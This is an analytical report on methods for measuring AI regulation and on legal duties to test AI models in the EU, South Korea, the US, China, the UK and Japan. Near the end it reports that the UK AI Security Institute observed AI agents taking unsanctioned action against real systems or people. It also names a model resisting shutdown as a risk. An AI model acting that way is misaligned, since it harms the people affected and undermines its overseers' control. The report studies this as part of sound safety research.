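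Developers of such tools often acknowledge this limit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring tool for AI bills that measures, partly by cosine similarity, how closely a text matches descriptions of five policy goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A legislator can use it to see whether a bill is mostly about consumer protection or export controls, but it does not assess whether a policy would work. Language models that classify whole documents can make a similar mistake. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that its models tended to label a document as covering a subject when it merely contained governance language.

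One remedy is to count modal verbs instead of deleting them. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment* (2026) extracted verbs and auxiliary verbs from AI policies at universities and business schools to judge how restrictive the language was. This would work fairly well for the EU AI Act, which, according to *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), uses "shall" for obligations, "shall not" for prohibitions, and "may" or "is empowered to" for permissions.

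Even there, a count of "shall" includes some sentences that impose nothing, such as the one that sets the date the Act enters into force. The count is less reliable outside a single statute, because a voluntary code or a bill that never passes can also be full of "must" or "shall". The force of these words depends on the document's status, which readers can't tell from a single sentence. People and language models also rank the words differently. In the table of modal expressions in *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), humans rank "must" above "ought to", while the language models put "ought to" first.

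Even a perfect count of binding sentences would not show how many are checkable, because it would include every duty to take "appropriate" measures. Laws also often state who checks a duty and what happens if it is not met in a different chapter from the duty itself, so someone has to read the provisions together.

### What the methods are good for

These objections apply to one use of the methods, and the case for other uses is strong. Nobody could have read 322,209 papers to learn how rarely researchers write about accountability, and the errors in the count are too small to explain a gap of 54 to one. A claim about an entire large literature needs a method like this, preferably with a sample read by hand, as Toney-Wails and colleagues did.

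Topic models can also track how topics change over time. BERTopic first finds topics in the whole corpus, then recalculates each word's weight for each period by counting only that period's texts. The logarithm in the formula stays the same across periods. In Grootendorst's example, a topic about cars might include "vehicle" throughout but gain "Tesla" and "self-driving" in 2020.

Golpayegani and colleagues compared the themes of EU documents before and after the AI Act. They found a shift from ethical AI, data governance and vulnerable groups towards enforcement, documentation and risk assessment, with less attention to environmental impact and the future of work. This change in vocabulary accompanied a real change in the law, so it provides some indirect evidence about obligation. However, the four later documents are the Act itself, two sets of Commission guidelines and a voluntary code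 of practice. All four date from the period of compliance language, but only the Act creates binding duties on its own.

In studying duties, topic models are perhaps most useful for finding the passages worth reading. When researchers split documents into sentences, BERTopic assigns each one to a cluster, so they can pull out every sentence in the clusters on testing, certification or incident reporting and ignore most of the rest. The clusters need not separate "should" from "shall", because a person will read the retrieved sentences.

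The program may miss some duties, either because a sentence is an outlier or because it falls into one of the incoherent clusters. Researchers can estimate the loss by reading a random sample of the sentences the program set aside. If a sample of 200 contains no duties, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the discarded sentences contain one. Among 10,000 discarded sentences, that could still mean up to 150 with duties, so researchers would need a much larger sample or a full reading before reporting that a country has no duty on a subject.

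## What reading each provision shows about written duties

In provision coding, researchers read the passages that software has found, split the laws and guidelines into separate rules, and fill in the same form for each rule. The form records what the rule demands, including who must act and whether the text binds them. In the dataset that Schwab and colleagues built this way, 85 of 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. That share depends on many decisions about which texts to include and how to label them, some of which change it by several percentage points.

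### From a document to a row of codes

To decide which documents to read for their twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues put each candidate through an eight-step flow chart. A document qualifies if it defines general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI. A document without a definition can still qualify if its rules respond to risks specific to these models. Losing control of a system and giving someone significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically count as such risks. An ordinary law on fraud or elections qualifies only if it names a harm such as voice cloning and expressly covers AI-generated material.

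Documents other than national strategies must also direct an identified actor to do something, which excludes catalogues of good practice. The remaining steps remove expired and withdrawn texts and sort the rest by legal status.

The test is so narrow that it excluded the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the only binding international treaty on AI, because the treaty covers AI systems in general and mentions neither of the two automatic risks. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it. A country with a strict law on software that ranks job applicants could likewise appear to have no rules. The 22 per cent figure therefore covers rules aimed at general-purpose AI, a small part of the law that applies to AI.

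In the next step, extraction, the researchers copied out every provision on their four subjects. They coded each one with a *codebook*, a list of fields and the values allowed for each. One field records how strong the language is, and its value for "should" depends on whether the body that issued the document has enforcement powers. The codebook went through fourteen major versions as the researchers found texts it did not fit.

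The codebook covers only some of the six questions that determine whether a requirement is checkable. It has a field for who must act and, for provisions on evaluation, fields for what is tested, the type of test and who performs it. It has no field for the pass mark, and it records the consequence of failure only for incident reporting. The dataset can therefore show how many provisions are binding, but not how many are checkable.

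### Would a second reader agree?

Two careful people can code the same sentence differently. To find out how often they do, researchers use double coding, in which two people code the same provisions without seeing each other's answers. The share of matching answers is a poor guide to reliability, because coders who guessed would also match some of the time, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

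κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the share of provisions on which the coders agree, and pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each call 20 of 100 provisions binding and agree on 80 of the 100:

| | Second coder: binding | Second coder: not binding | Total |
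|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: binding | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First coder: not binding | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

By chance, both coders would say "binding" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of provisions and "not binding" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, so the expected chance agreement, pe, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The coders agree mostly on the easy cases. Of the 30 provisions that at least one coder called binding, both called only 10 binding. If each had called half the provisions binding and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6. The same level of agreement therefore gives a lower kappa when a label is rare, which suits this subject because binding duties are rare.

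Both coders in the example would also report that 20 per cent of provisions are binding, so matching totals are no evidence that the individual labels are reliable.

Schwab and colleagues do not report kappa, a measure of how consistently researchers apply the same labels. One of five researchers covered each jurisdiction, and a second researcher had to confirm a record only if its coding was flagged as low-confidence. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest. An expert on Kenya can notice a missing Kenyan bill, but would find it hard to tell whether two researchers used the label "enforceable" differently for Kenya and India.

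The dataset has 587 records, of which 382 are provisions and 205 are confirmed absences. For 471 of these records, a language model also did the first reading. It located the text and proposed the codes, and a researcher then checked every field against the source. This check probably caught most plain errors. But the researcher saw the proposed codes first, so nobody knows how many of them an independent coder would change.

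Schwab and colleagues treat a 2025 resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice, on AI in the courts, as hard law in their findings but list it as soft law in their references. The resolution appears to supply ten of the 85 binding provisions, so counting it as soft law would lower the binding share from 22 per cent to just under 20. The paper also gives both sixteen and fifteen as the number of jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas. Germany may account for the difference, since it reaches three only if EU law counts.

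### Five principles, 74 requirements

Giardini and Fritz built their earlier mapping from the OECD's five principles. They broke these down into the 74 regulatory requirements, such as a duty to label AI-generated content, and tagged the 11 rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. The rulebooks came from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea and the United States.

The rulebooks differ on three layers, the first of which is priorities. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) measures these by the share of requirements that serve each principle. Accountability makes up more than 40 per cent of the requirements in the EU AI Act and more than 30 per cent of those in the American rulebooks. In China, more than 30 per cent serve fairness, a larger share than anywhere else. Safety makes up about 20 per cent across the jurisdictions.

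The second layer is the choice of requirement. To make AI transparent, some governments give people a right to information, others require companies to publish it, and others require watermarks on AI-generated content. This choice can affect which regulator is in charge. Digital Policy Alert found that governments implement the transparency principle through consumer protection, content moderation and compliance rules, and the safety principle through six policy areas.

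The third layer is detail. Two governments may both require watermarks but for different types of content, so the same product could comply in one country and break the rules in the other.

The 74 requirements occur 744 times in the 11 rulebooks. Only three appear in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination, and disclosure of the system's technical documentation. More than a third appear in only one or two. An outsider can check the disclosure duty fairly easily by asking for the documents, but non-discrimination is much harder to check unless the text also says which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

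The measured divergence depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the rules. If they had split watermarking into separate requirements for images, audio and text, more requirements would have appeared in only one or two places, even though the laws were the same. If they had used five broad headings instead of 74, the rulebooks would have looked nearly uniform. The finding that governments share principles but not duties still holds, because companies have to comply with the detailed requirements, but the exact fraction of shared requirements is much less meaningful.

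The authors published their first results in April 2024, revised them on 25 June to match the OECD's updated principles, and released the full report on 27 June. The numbers therefore date from mid-2024, before the EU AI Act entered into force and about six months before South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law. The tags record what a paragraph is about but not whether it binds anyone, which depends on the status of the rulebook.

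### Mandatory words, voluntary documents

Schwab and colleagues coded the force of the wording and the force of the document separately. By wording, their 382 provisions divide as follows:

| Wording | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation by a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| Requirement, such as "must" | 94 | 25% |
| Prohibition, such as "shall not" | 64 | 17% |
| Recommendation by a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
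| Standing task for a public body | 27 | 7% |
| Duty to report | 9 | 2% |
| Permission, such as "may" | 7 | 2% |

The provisions include 167 requirements, prohibitions and duties to report. Only 85 provisions of any kind are in binding law, so at least 82 of the 167 are in non-binding documents, such as voluntary guidance and bills that have not passed. Counting "must" and "shall" would therefore give about twice as many duties as the law contains.

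The European Union has 26 of the 85 binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half. The United Kingdom has 12 and South Korea 8. The researchers count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own. Two of these, France and Germany, are subject to EU law, so companies there face all 26 EU provisions. A third, the United Arab Emirates, has two binding provisions, but they apply only in a financial free zone in Dubai. The other seven have nothing binding on general-purpose AI in force at any level: Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland.

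The binding share also depends on which provisions are counted. Because strategies are exempt from the test that other documents must pass, the 382 provisions include 56 promises governments made about their own future actions. Without these, the binding share would be about 26 per cent.

The number of provisions a country has is a poor guide to how strong its obligations are. Australia has 45 provisions and Britain 44, while South Korea has only 16. But half of the Korean provisions are binding, and together they link a definition to a threshold of training computation and then to duties on companies. Britain's 12 binding provisions are all in two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none of them places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The counts also depend on how a law is divided, because one long section that imposes four duties on a company is usually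 counted as one record, while four short sections with one duty each are counted as four. Schwab and colleagues warn that their counts show where governance content is dense, not where obligations are strong.

The binding share also does not show whether a duty falls on the companies that build the models. Outside the EU, almost none of the binding text requires developers to test their models or report serious incidents.

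### Definitions and what they are for

No one can check a duty on "general-purpose AI" without knowing which models the term covers. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions in 42 of their 101 documents. Only five of the 20 binding documents define the class of systems they regulate, compared with nearly half of the others. They conclude that governments are most precise in the documents where precision has the least consequence.

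The numbers support only the weaker claim that non-binding documents define the term more often. They don't show whether those definitions are precise. Eighteen of the 52 definitions describe generative AI only by what it produces, such as text or images, without mentioning scale, training or range of tasks. Only the EU and South Korea use a number to decide which models are covered, and both do so in binding law.

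Some binding laws also have little need for a definition. Peru's only entry, for example, is a criminal statute. If a law makes it a crime to do something with AI-generated material, a court has to decide whether the accused did it, whatever type of model was used. The lack of a definition is a more serious defect in a law that regulates the models themselves, because developers must know whether their models are covered.

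Laws with exact thresholds can still classify the same model differently. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. South Korea's decree sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the extra duties in Europe but not in South Korea. An outsider could check both computing thresholds if the developer disclosed the number of operations. The Korean tests of severity and of the state of the art leave more room for argument.

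### A European ruler

Schwab and colleagues judged definitions on six dimensions: large scale, ability to do many tasks, training on large amounts of unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high potential impact. Only the EU covers all six, but this result is partly circular because the dimensions draw on the EU AI Act. They tried to reduce the bias by accepting definitions that cover only generative AI and by setting a lower bar for systemic risk than the EU does.

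The choice of subjects may favour Europe as well. Assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and reporting serious incidents are all duties the EU AI Act places on providers of the most powerful models. A country that relied instead on liability law, which lets victims sue developers after harm occurs, would score poorly.

A voluntary code written by an organisation without a governance role counts only if following it creates a formal presumption that the company complies with binding law. Schwab and colleagues argue that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not create this presumption, yet their sample includes it. It may have qualified instead because EU institutions were involved in it. The code adds to the EU's total of provisions but not to its 26 binding ones, so the binding count is the safer basis for comparison.

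The sample excludes the United States and China, so it omits two laws that bind developers or providers. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and China's 2023 measures on generative AI impose duties on providers. The finding that governments rarely bind developers therefore applies only to countries that regulate models developed elsewhere.

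### Guidance that companies obey

Coding provisions by legal form can also understate a document's effect. None of Japan's 25 provisions is in hard law, but its companies reportedly obey ministry guidance. Schwab and colleagues report two similar cases. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. In Chile, the industry at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation that companies be open about their use of AI, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

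The evidence is thin, since it rests on one or a few experts in each country. The Chilean case is the most persuasive because anyone can check it by opening a chatbot. The mechanism in the Emirates is also plausible because a financial supervisor already licenses and regularly meets the firms it writes to, so its advice has weight that a ministry's open letter to industry lacks.

If companies treated all 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers as binding, the share of binding provisions would rise from 22 to about 37 per cent. Counting all of Japan's provisions as well would raise it to 43 per cent at most. Most provisions would still bind nobody, unless companies in many other countries also obey guidance from bodies that cannot punish them.

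A guideline also does not become checkable just because companies follow it. A Japanese company that wants to follow a vague guideline still has to guess what would satisfy the ministry. The ministry may tell the company privately, which could work well for both, but an outsider would have nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

### A scale for enforceability

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for comparing the policies of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It scores each one's whole "portfolio", meaning all the official documents in force or adopted by a stated date. This prevents an evaluator from judging a country by its best-known law, or from adding a favourable document after seeing a weak score.

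The framework has 25 criteria in five categories, and each criterion has several parts. Evaluators score every part on the same scale:

1. Absent: a defined search finds no relevant provision.
2. Minimal or vague: the documents mention the issue but make no specific commitment.
3. Basic or partial: there is a concrete provision with important gaps.
4. Substantial or clear: clear provisions cover the main points and explain how they work.
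5. Comprehensive or specified: the text sets out the responsible actor and the procedure in detail, along with enforcement where relevant.

If the evaluators cannot tell whether a provision exists, for example because they lack a reliable translation, they mark the part "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. Like recording a confirmed absence, this distinguishes a missing rule from missing information.

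Enforceability, one of the 25 criteria, covers the legal status of the rules, how to detect violations, corrective action, sanctions and routes for review. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored the eight portfolios, and they give illustrative scores for only one part of enforceability, legal force. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI law would each get 5, and Singapore's voluntary governance framework would get 2, even though its guidance is detailed.

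The illustration shows that a high score for force gives little information about a particular duty. South Korea's 5 applies to the whole statute, including an article that may only provide a basis for voluntary certification. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is also a statute, but the government can at most request information, issue guidance and make non-compliance public. The act carries no fines for companies, so it would score high for legal status and low for sanctions.

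Under the default weights, enforceability has little influence on the overall score. Each category counts for a fifth of the score, and enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for one-thirtieth. A country that moved from 1 to 5 on every part of enforceability would raise its overall score by only 0.13 points. Clarity, enforceability and measurability, the three criteria closest to checkability, together make up a tenth of the total, so their individual scores are a better guide than the total to whether duties are checkable. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results, and they allow other weights if evaluators declare them in advance.

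They also ask two evaluators to score each portfolio independently and to calculate agreement before discussing their differences. On an ordered scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, so they recommend a weighted form of kappa that gives partial credit. Two scores one step apart on a five-point scale get three-quarters of full credit with linear weights and fifteen-sixteenths with quadratic weights. The choice of weights can change the result considerably, so the framework requires evaluators to declare it.

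### Language models as coders

Independent double coding of long legal texts is slow and expensive, so language models are an obvious candidate for the work. In a pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET compared five models with six human reviewers and acknowledged that the models failed on the category "governance failure". This fits the over-labelling that the initiative described in its map of AGORA. Almost every AI law sets up committees, reports and oversight, so a model that reacts to such words will apply the label to almost every law.

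Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the simpler task of scoring policy texts from 0 to 100 on five policy goals. They then compared the results with scores from their own similarity-based system, which covers the same goals. They concluded that commercial models "flatten" policies by giving the main theme a high score and secondary aims very low ones. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, Gemini and Grok both gave antitrust 100, while Gemini gave industrial policy 2.5 and Grok gave it 0. The researchers' system gave antitrust 50 and industrial policy 39.

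But the comparison shows only that the methods differ, because no human coders supplied correct scores to check them against. The researchers' system also flattens differences between laws. It gave the AI provisions of an American defence act 49 for antitrust, almost the same score as it gave the Digital Markets Act. Most of its scores fall between 40 and 65, and Carvão and colleagues accept that the underlying technique may compress them into that range. The commercial models may well have missed some secondary aims, but giving a defence act and a competition law similar antitrust scores is hardly more accurate. The researchers also tested each commercial model with only one prompt, and companies have since replaced several of the models.

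They then applied their system and two of the commercial models to 883 documents from AGORA. All three produced broadly similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. As with the two human coders who both found 20 binding provisions, they could have reached similar totals while disagreeing about many individual documents.

The researchers' system cannot tell whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something, so a duty to audit and an exemption from audits could get the same score. A language model that reads the sentence can usually tell them apart. It can also quote the words it relied on, so a person can check them against the law.

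Models are most useful for coding provisions when they work separately from people. If a model codes every provision and a researcher codes a random sample without seeing the model's answers, the team can use kappa to measure their agreement on each field. Agreement would probably vary a good deal between fields. Finding a 72-hour deadline is easy, but deciding whether a recommendation is backed by a regulator's power requires knowledge of the regulator. Researchers could then leave the reliable fields to the model and spend their time on the others. They would still need two people to code part of the sample independently, because a model can only be as good as the human standard used to judge it.

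## Duties to test AI systems

Few government provisions on testing AI systems require developers to test them. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only six are in binding law. Two of the six don't require anyone to test or check anything. A third requires the European Commission to assess certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on the market, and a fourth, in a Brazilian resolution, calls for audits of the impact assessments that courts make of their own AI. Only Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law apply to the company that built the model, and on a close reading the Korean article imposes no duty to test.

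The other 130 provisions are guidance, strategies and bills. They address the organisation that uses a system about as often (43 provisions) as the one that provides it (40). Another 23 set up a resource such as a safety institute or testing toolkit but do not require anyone to use it. Bills in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya would bind developers, but none has passed. Chile's has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect it to go further in its present form.

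The provisions also use the word "test" for very different activities, of which Schwab and colleagues counted sixteen. A capability test measures what a model can do. In red-teaming, people attack the model as a hostile user would. A security test looks for ways to break into the computers that hold the model and does not measure the model's behaviour. A human uplift test gives the same task to people with the model and people with only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compares the results. Only this method measures what the model adds to what a user could already do, but it appears just twice, in the EU's code of practice and in the published approach of the UK AI Security Institute.

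Safety testing is the most commonly required type. It appears in 21 provisions, most of which set no pass mark. A company required only to "test for safety" can choose its own questions and pass mark, then truthfully report that it passed.

### The European Union: a number for entry, a clause for the test

The EU presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it applies its strictest requirements for such models to them. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second but achieve a third of that in practice. Together the chips perform about 3.3 × 10^18 operations a second, so they cross the threshold after about 35 days. The company can do this calculation before training starts, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission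 can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold only determines who has to run the tests and doesn't measure what the model does.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It sets no benchmark or error rate. In legal terms, "state of the art" is a standard rather than a rule, so its meaning depends on whoever has authority to apply it.

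The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and the AI Office was the only one that could act on its findings.

Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must do so by some other adequate means. Most of the large developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

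The safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators may choose among methods such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. They must make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it the tools a determined user would, because a careless test underestimates what a dangerous model can do. The company sends the AI Office a report with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the scores.

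The company also sets the pass mark. It has to define levels of risk in measurable terms, based mainly on what the model can do, and decide in advance which levels it would not accept. To take an invented example, a company could rule out a model that lets people without laboratory training complete a certain step in at least half of their attempts. An evaluator could test that, but a competitor could set the threshold at nine-tenths, and the same model could fail at one company and pass at the other. The safeguard against lax levels is the AI Office, which has to be willing to tell a company that its definition is too generous.

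The Act has a separate testing duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. McCormack and Bendechache note that the documentation must report the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. The provider again chooses the metrics and thresholds, but it must record them before testing, so changing them after seeing the results would leave a trace. The EU postponed these rules when it amended the Act in 2026.

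### South Korea: support for testing, and a duty to assess

Schwab and colleagues write in their findings that Article 30 of the Korean act requires developers to test their models, but in their abstract they report no such duty outside the EU. The text of Article 30 supports the abstract.

The article's heading, in the translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". The article allows the science minister to support companies' voluntary checks, for instance by issuing guidelines, training experts and helping small firms with the cost. It also directs public bodies to give priority to products that have passed such checks. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), a press release on the National Assembly's vote, likewise presents the article as a basis for government support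 of private-sector verification.

The only clause of Article 30 directed at companies covers high-impact AI, which CSET's translation defines as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy supply, loans and school assessment. In the wording of Chambers and Partners' *A New Era for AI*, companies should "endeavor" to obtain verification and certification before providing such systems. A company that tries and fails has complied, and it would be hard to prove that a company had not tried. Article 30 is therefore binding, but it does not require any developer to test its systems. If it is excluded, Article 55 is the only binding provision among the 136 that requires developers to test their models.

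Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act is a better candidate for a duty to test. It covers systems whose training used at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set by presidential decree, and that also meet the decree's conditions on severity and the state of the art. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls these systems "high-performance" AI. The company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the minister. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, traces part of the idea to California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Park found no Korean model above the computation threshold and only a few American ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, and his figures for those were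 estimates.

Article 32 does not mention testing, so a company could perhaps satisfy it with a careful written analysis and no experiments. The minister decides the details and must publish the methods for carrying out the duty, and the ministry has issued a guideline on the subject. Park considers the guideline's obligations broad and ambiguous and points out, in another context, that the ministry's guidelines do not bind the courts. If the ministry's official notice specified particular tests, Article 32 would become a testing duty without a new vote in the National Assembly. For now, it is a binding duty to assess risk, and Schwab and colleagues classify it as one.

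Most obligations in South Korea's AI Framework Act apply to high-impact AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). For such AI, the act requires a plan to protect users, but only a guideline lists "testing and evaluation" as part of that plan. The minister may recommend that companies follow the guideline but cannot order them to. The ministry has also interpreted "high-impact" so narrowly that, by its own account, few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at the highest levels of automation. A company that breaks the act risks a corrective order and a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), hundreds of times lower than the European maximum.

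### The United States: publishing what the company chose to do

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules by the law firm White & Case, describes American regulation as mostly the work of the states. An executive order of October 2023 directed developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their red-teaming results to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework. Park lists their six subjects, which range from child protection to worker training and do not include testing the most capable models. Federal agencies have also filed motions to join lawsuits that seek to block state AI laws.

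California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches them. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

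California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it published and bars it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law leaves the developer to decide which tests to run and what results are acceptable. If a framework promises a biological weapons evaluation before every release, an outsider can look for the results in the next report. A developer that promises only to "consider appropriate evaluations" can comply without giving outsiders any specific result to look for. Europe's code also lets the company write its own thresholds, but the AI Office can reject them, whereas California's attorney general has no clear power to find a threshold too lenient.

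SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition is precise but not testable, because no evaluation of a model produces an expected number of deaths. A developer has to use test scores to argue whether a model could cause such harm, and experts could easily disagree about the argument.

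The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to replace most of these requirements with publication duties similar to California's. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For anyone who wants to check a developer's claims, losing the repeatable records was probably worse than losing the ban, because others could have used those records to find out whether the conclusions in the developer's published summary hold.

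### China: a worked example with numbers

China has gone furthest in setting numerical test requirements. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025 and grew out of a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. The "GB/T" prefix marks a recommended standard, which is not binding on its own. However, rules from 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators expect the assessment to meet the standard, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to be able to launch its service.

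The standard covers both the data that a company trains its model on and the answers that the service gives:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
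| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The company draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it writes itself and must keep up to date. The bank must cover 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violation of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of particular services. It must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others.

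The standard specifies what to measure, how to measure it, and what threshold to meet more precisely than any Western text. The last two rows of the table are particularly well designed. A company could pass a refusal test with a service that refuses everything, so the standard also limits how often the service may refuse harmless questions. A service that answers everything would meet that limit but fail the refusal test.

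The sample is also large enough that two honest testers with the same bank and the same idea of an acceptable answer would nearly always reach the same verdict. The service passes the test of its answers if no more than 100 of the 1,000 are unacceptable. A service that would answer 92 per cent of all the questions in the bank acceptably passes about 99 times in 100, and one that would answer 88 per cent acceptably passes about 3 times in 100. The result depends on luck only when the true figure is very close to 90 per cent, and at exactly 90 per cent the service passes about half the time.

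The first difficulty in interpreting the verdict is that it averages results across all risks. A risk with only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 contributes about ten to the sample. A service could answer all of them unacceptably and lose only about one percentage point. It could fail completely on nine such risks, lose about nine points and still pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would need a larger sample, since ten questions are far too few to measure a rate.

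A test with a fixed list of questions also does not measure how a service responds to a user who keeps trying. Suppose a service refuses 95 per cent of forbidden requests, which meets the standard, and a user tries 20 wordings of the same request. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. The service may refuse a request however the user phrases it, or a known trick may work every time, and testers cannot tell these cases apart from the pass rate alone.

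Because the company writes the question bank, it can also adjust its service to those questions. If it does, the test result shows how the service handles familiar questions but poorly predicts how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

Finally, the test measures a service's output, and none of its 31 risks concerns whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, break into a computer network on its own or resist being shut down. Eight of the risks concern political and ideological content. A pass is therefore good evidence that a service meets the Chinese government's expectations about content. Meeting those expectations would fit ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness, but a requirement can be checkable and still have little to do with safety.

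### Testing by the state, or by choice

Several governments have built the ability to test AI systems without requiring developers to take part. The UK AI Security Institute, the best known example, measures the capabilities of frontier models, attacks them, studies how much they help people and checks whether their safeguards hold. The institute has no statutory mandate, and companies choose which models to submit. It can publish its findings but cannot make a developer change a model.

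The institute's tests can be more searching than any a statute prescribes. According to Schwab and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Two frontier developers published similar accounts the same month. Tests fixed in law would probably not have revealed this behaviour. But a developer that disliked such findings could stop submitting models, and the institute would have no remedy under British law.

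Canada's 2026 strategy promises to expand the country's safety institute. Its voluntary code for advanced generative AI includes red-teaming but has little influence. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the major frontier developers have not signed it.

Japan relies on its power as a buyer. Its 2026 procurement guideline attaches check sheets to government purchases of generative AI, and vendors must go through the items before release and again after a major update. A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore them. The official responsible, a ministry's chief AI officer, reports within the government and has no power over the developer. The government can still penalize a vendor by refusing to buy, without the expense of going to court. This threat is much weaker against a foreign developer that earns only a tiny part of its income from Japanese government contracts.

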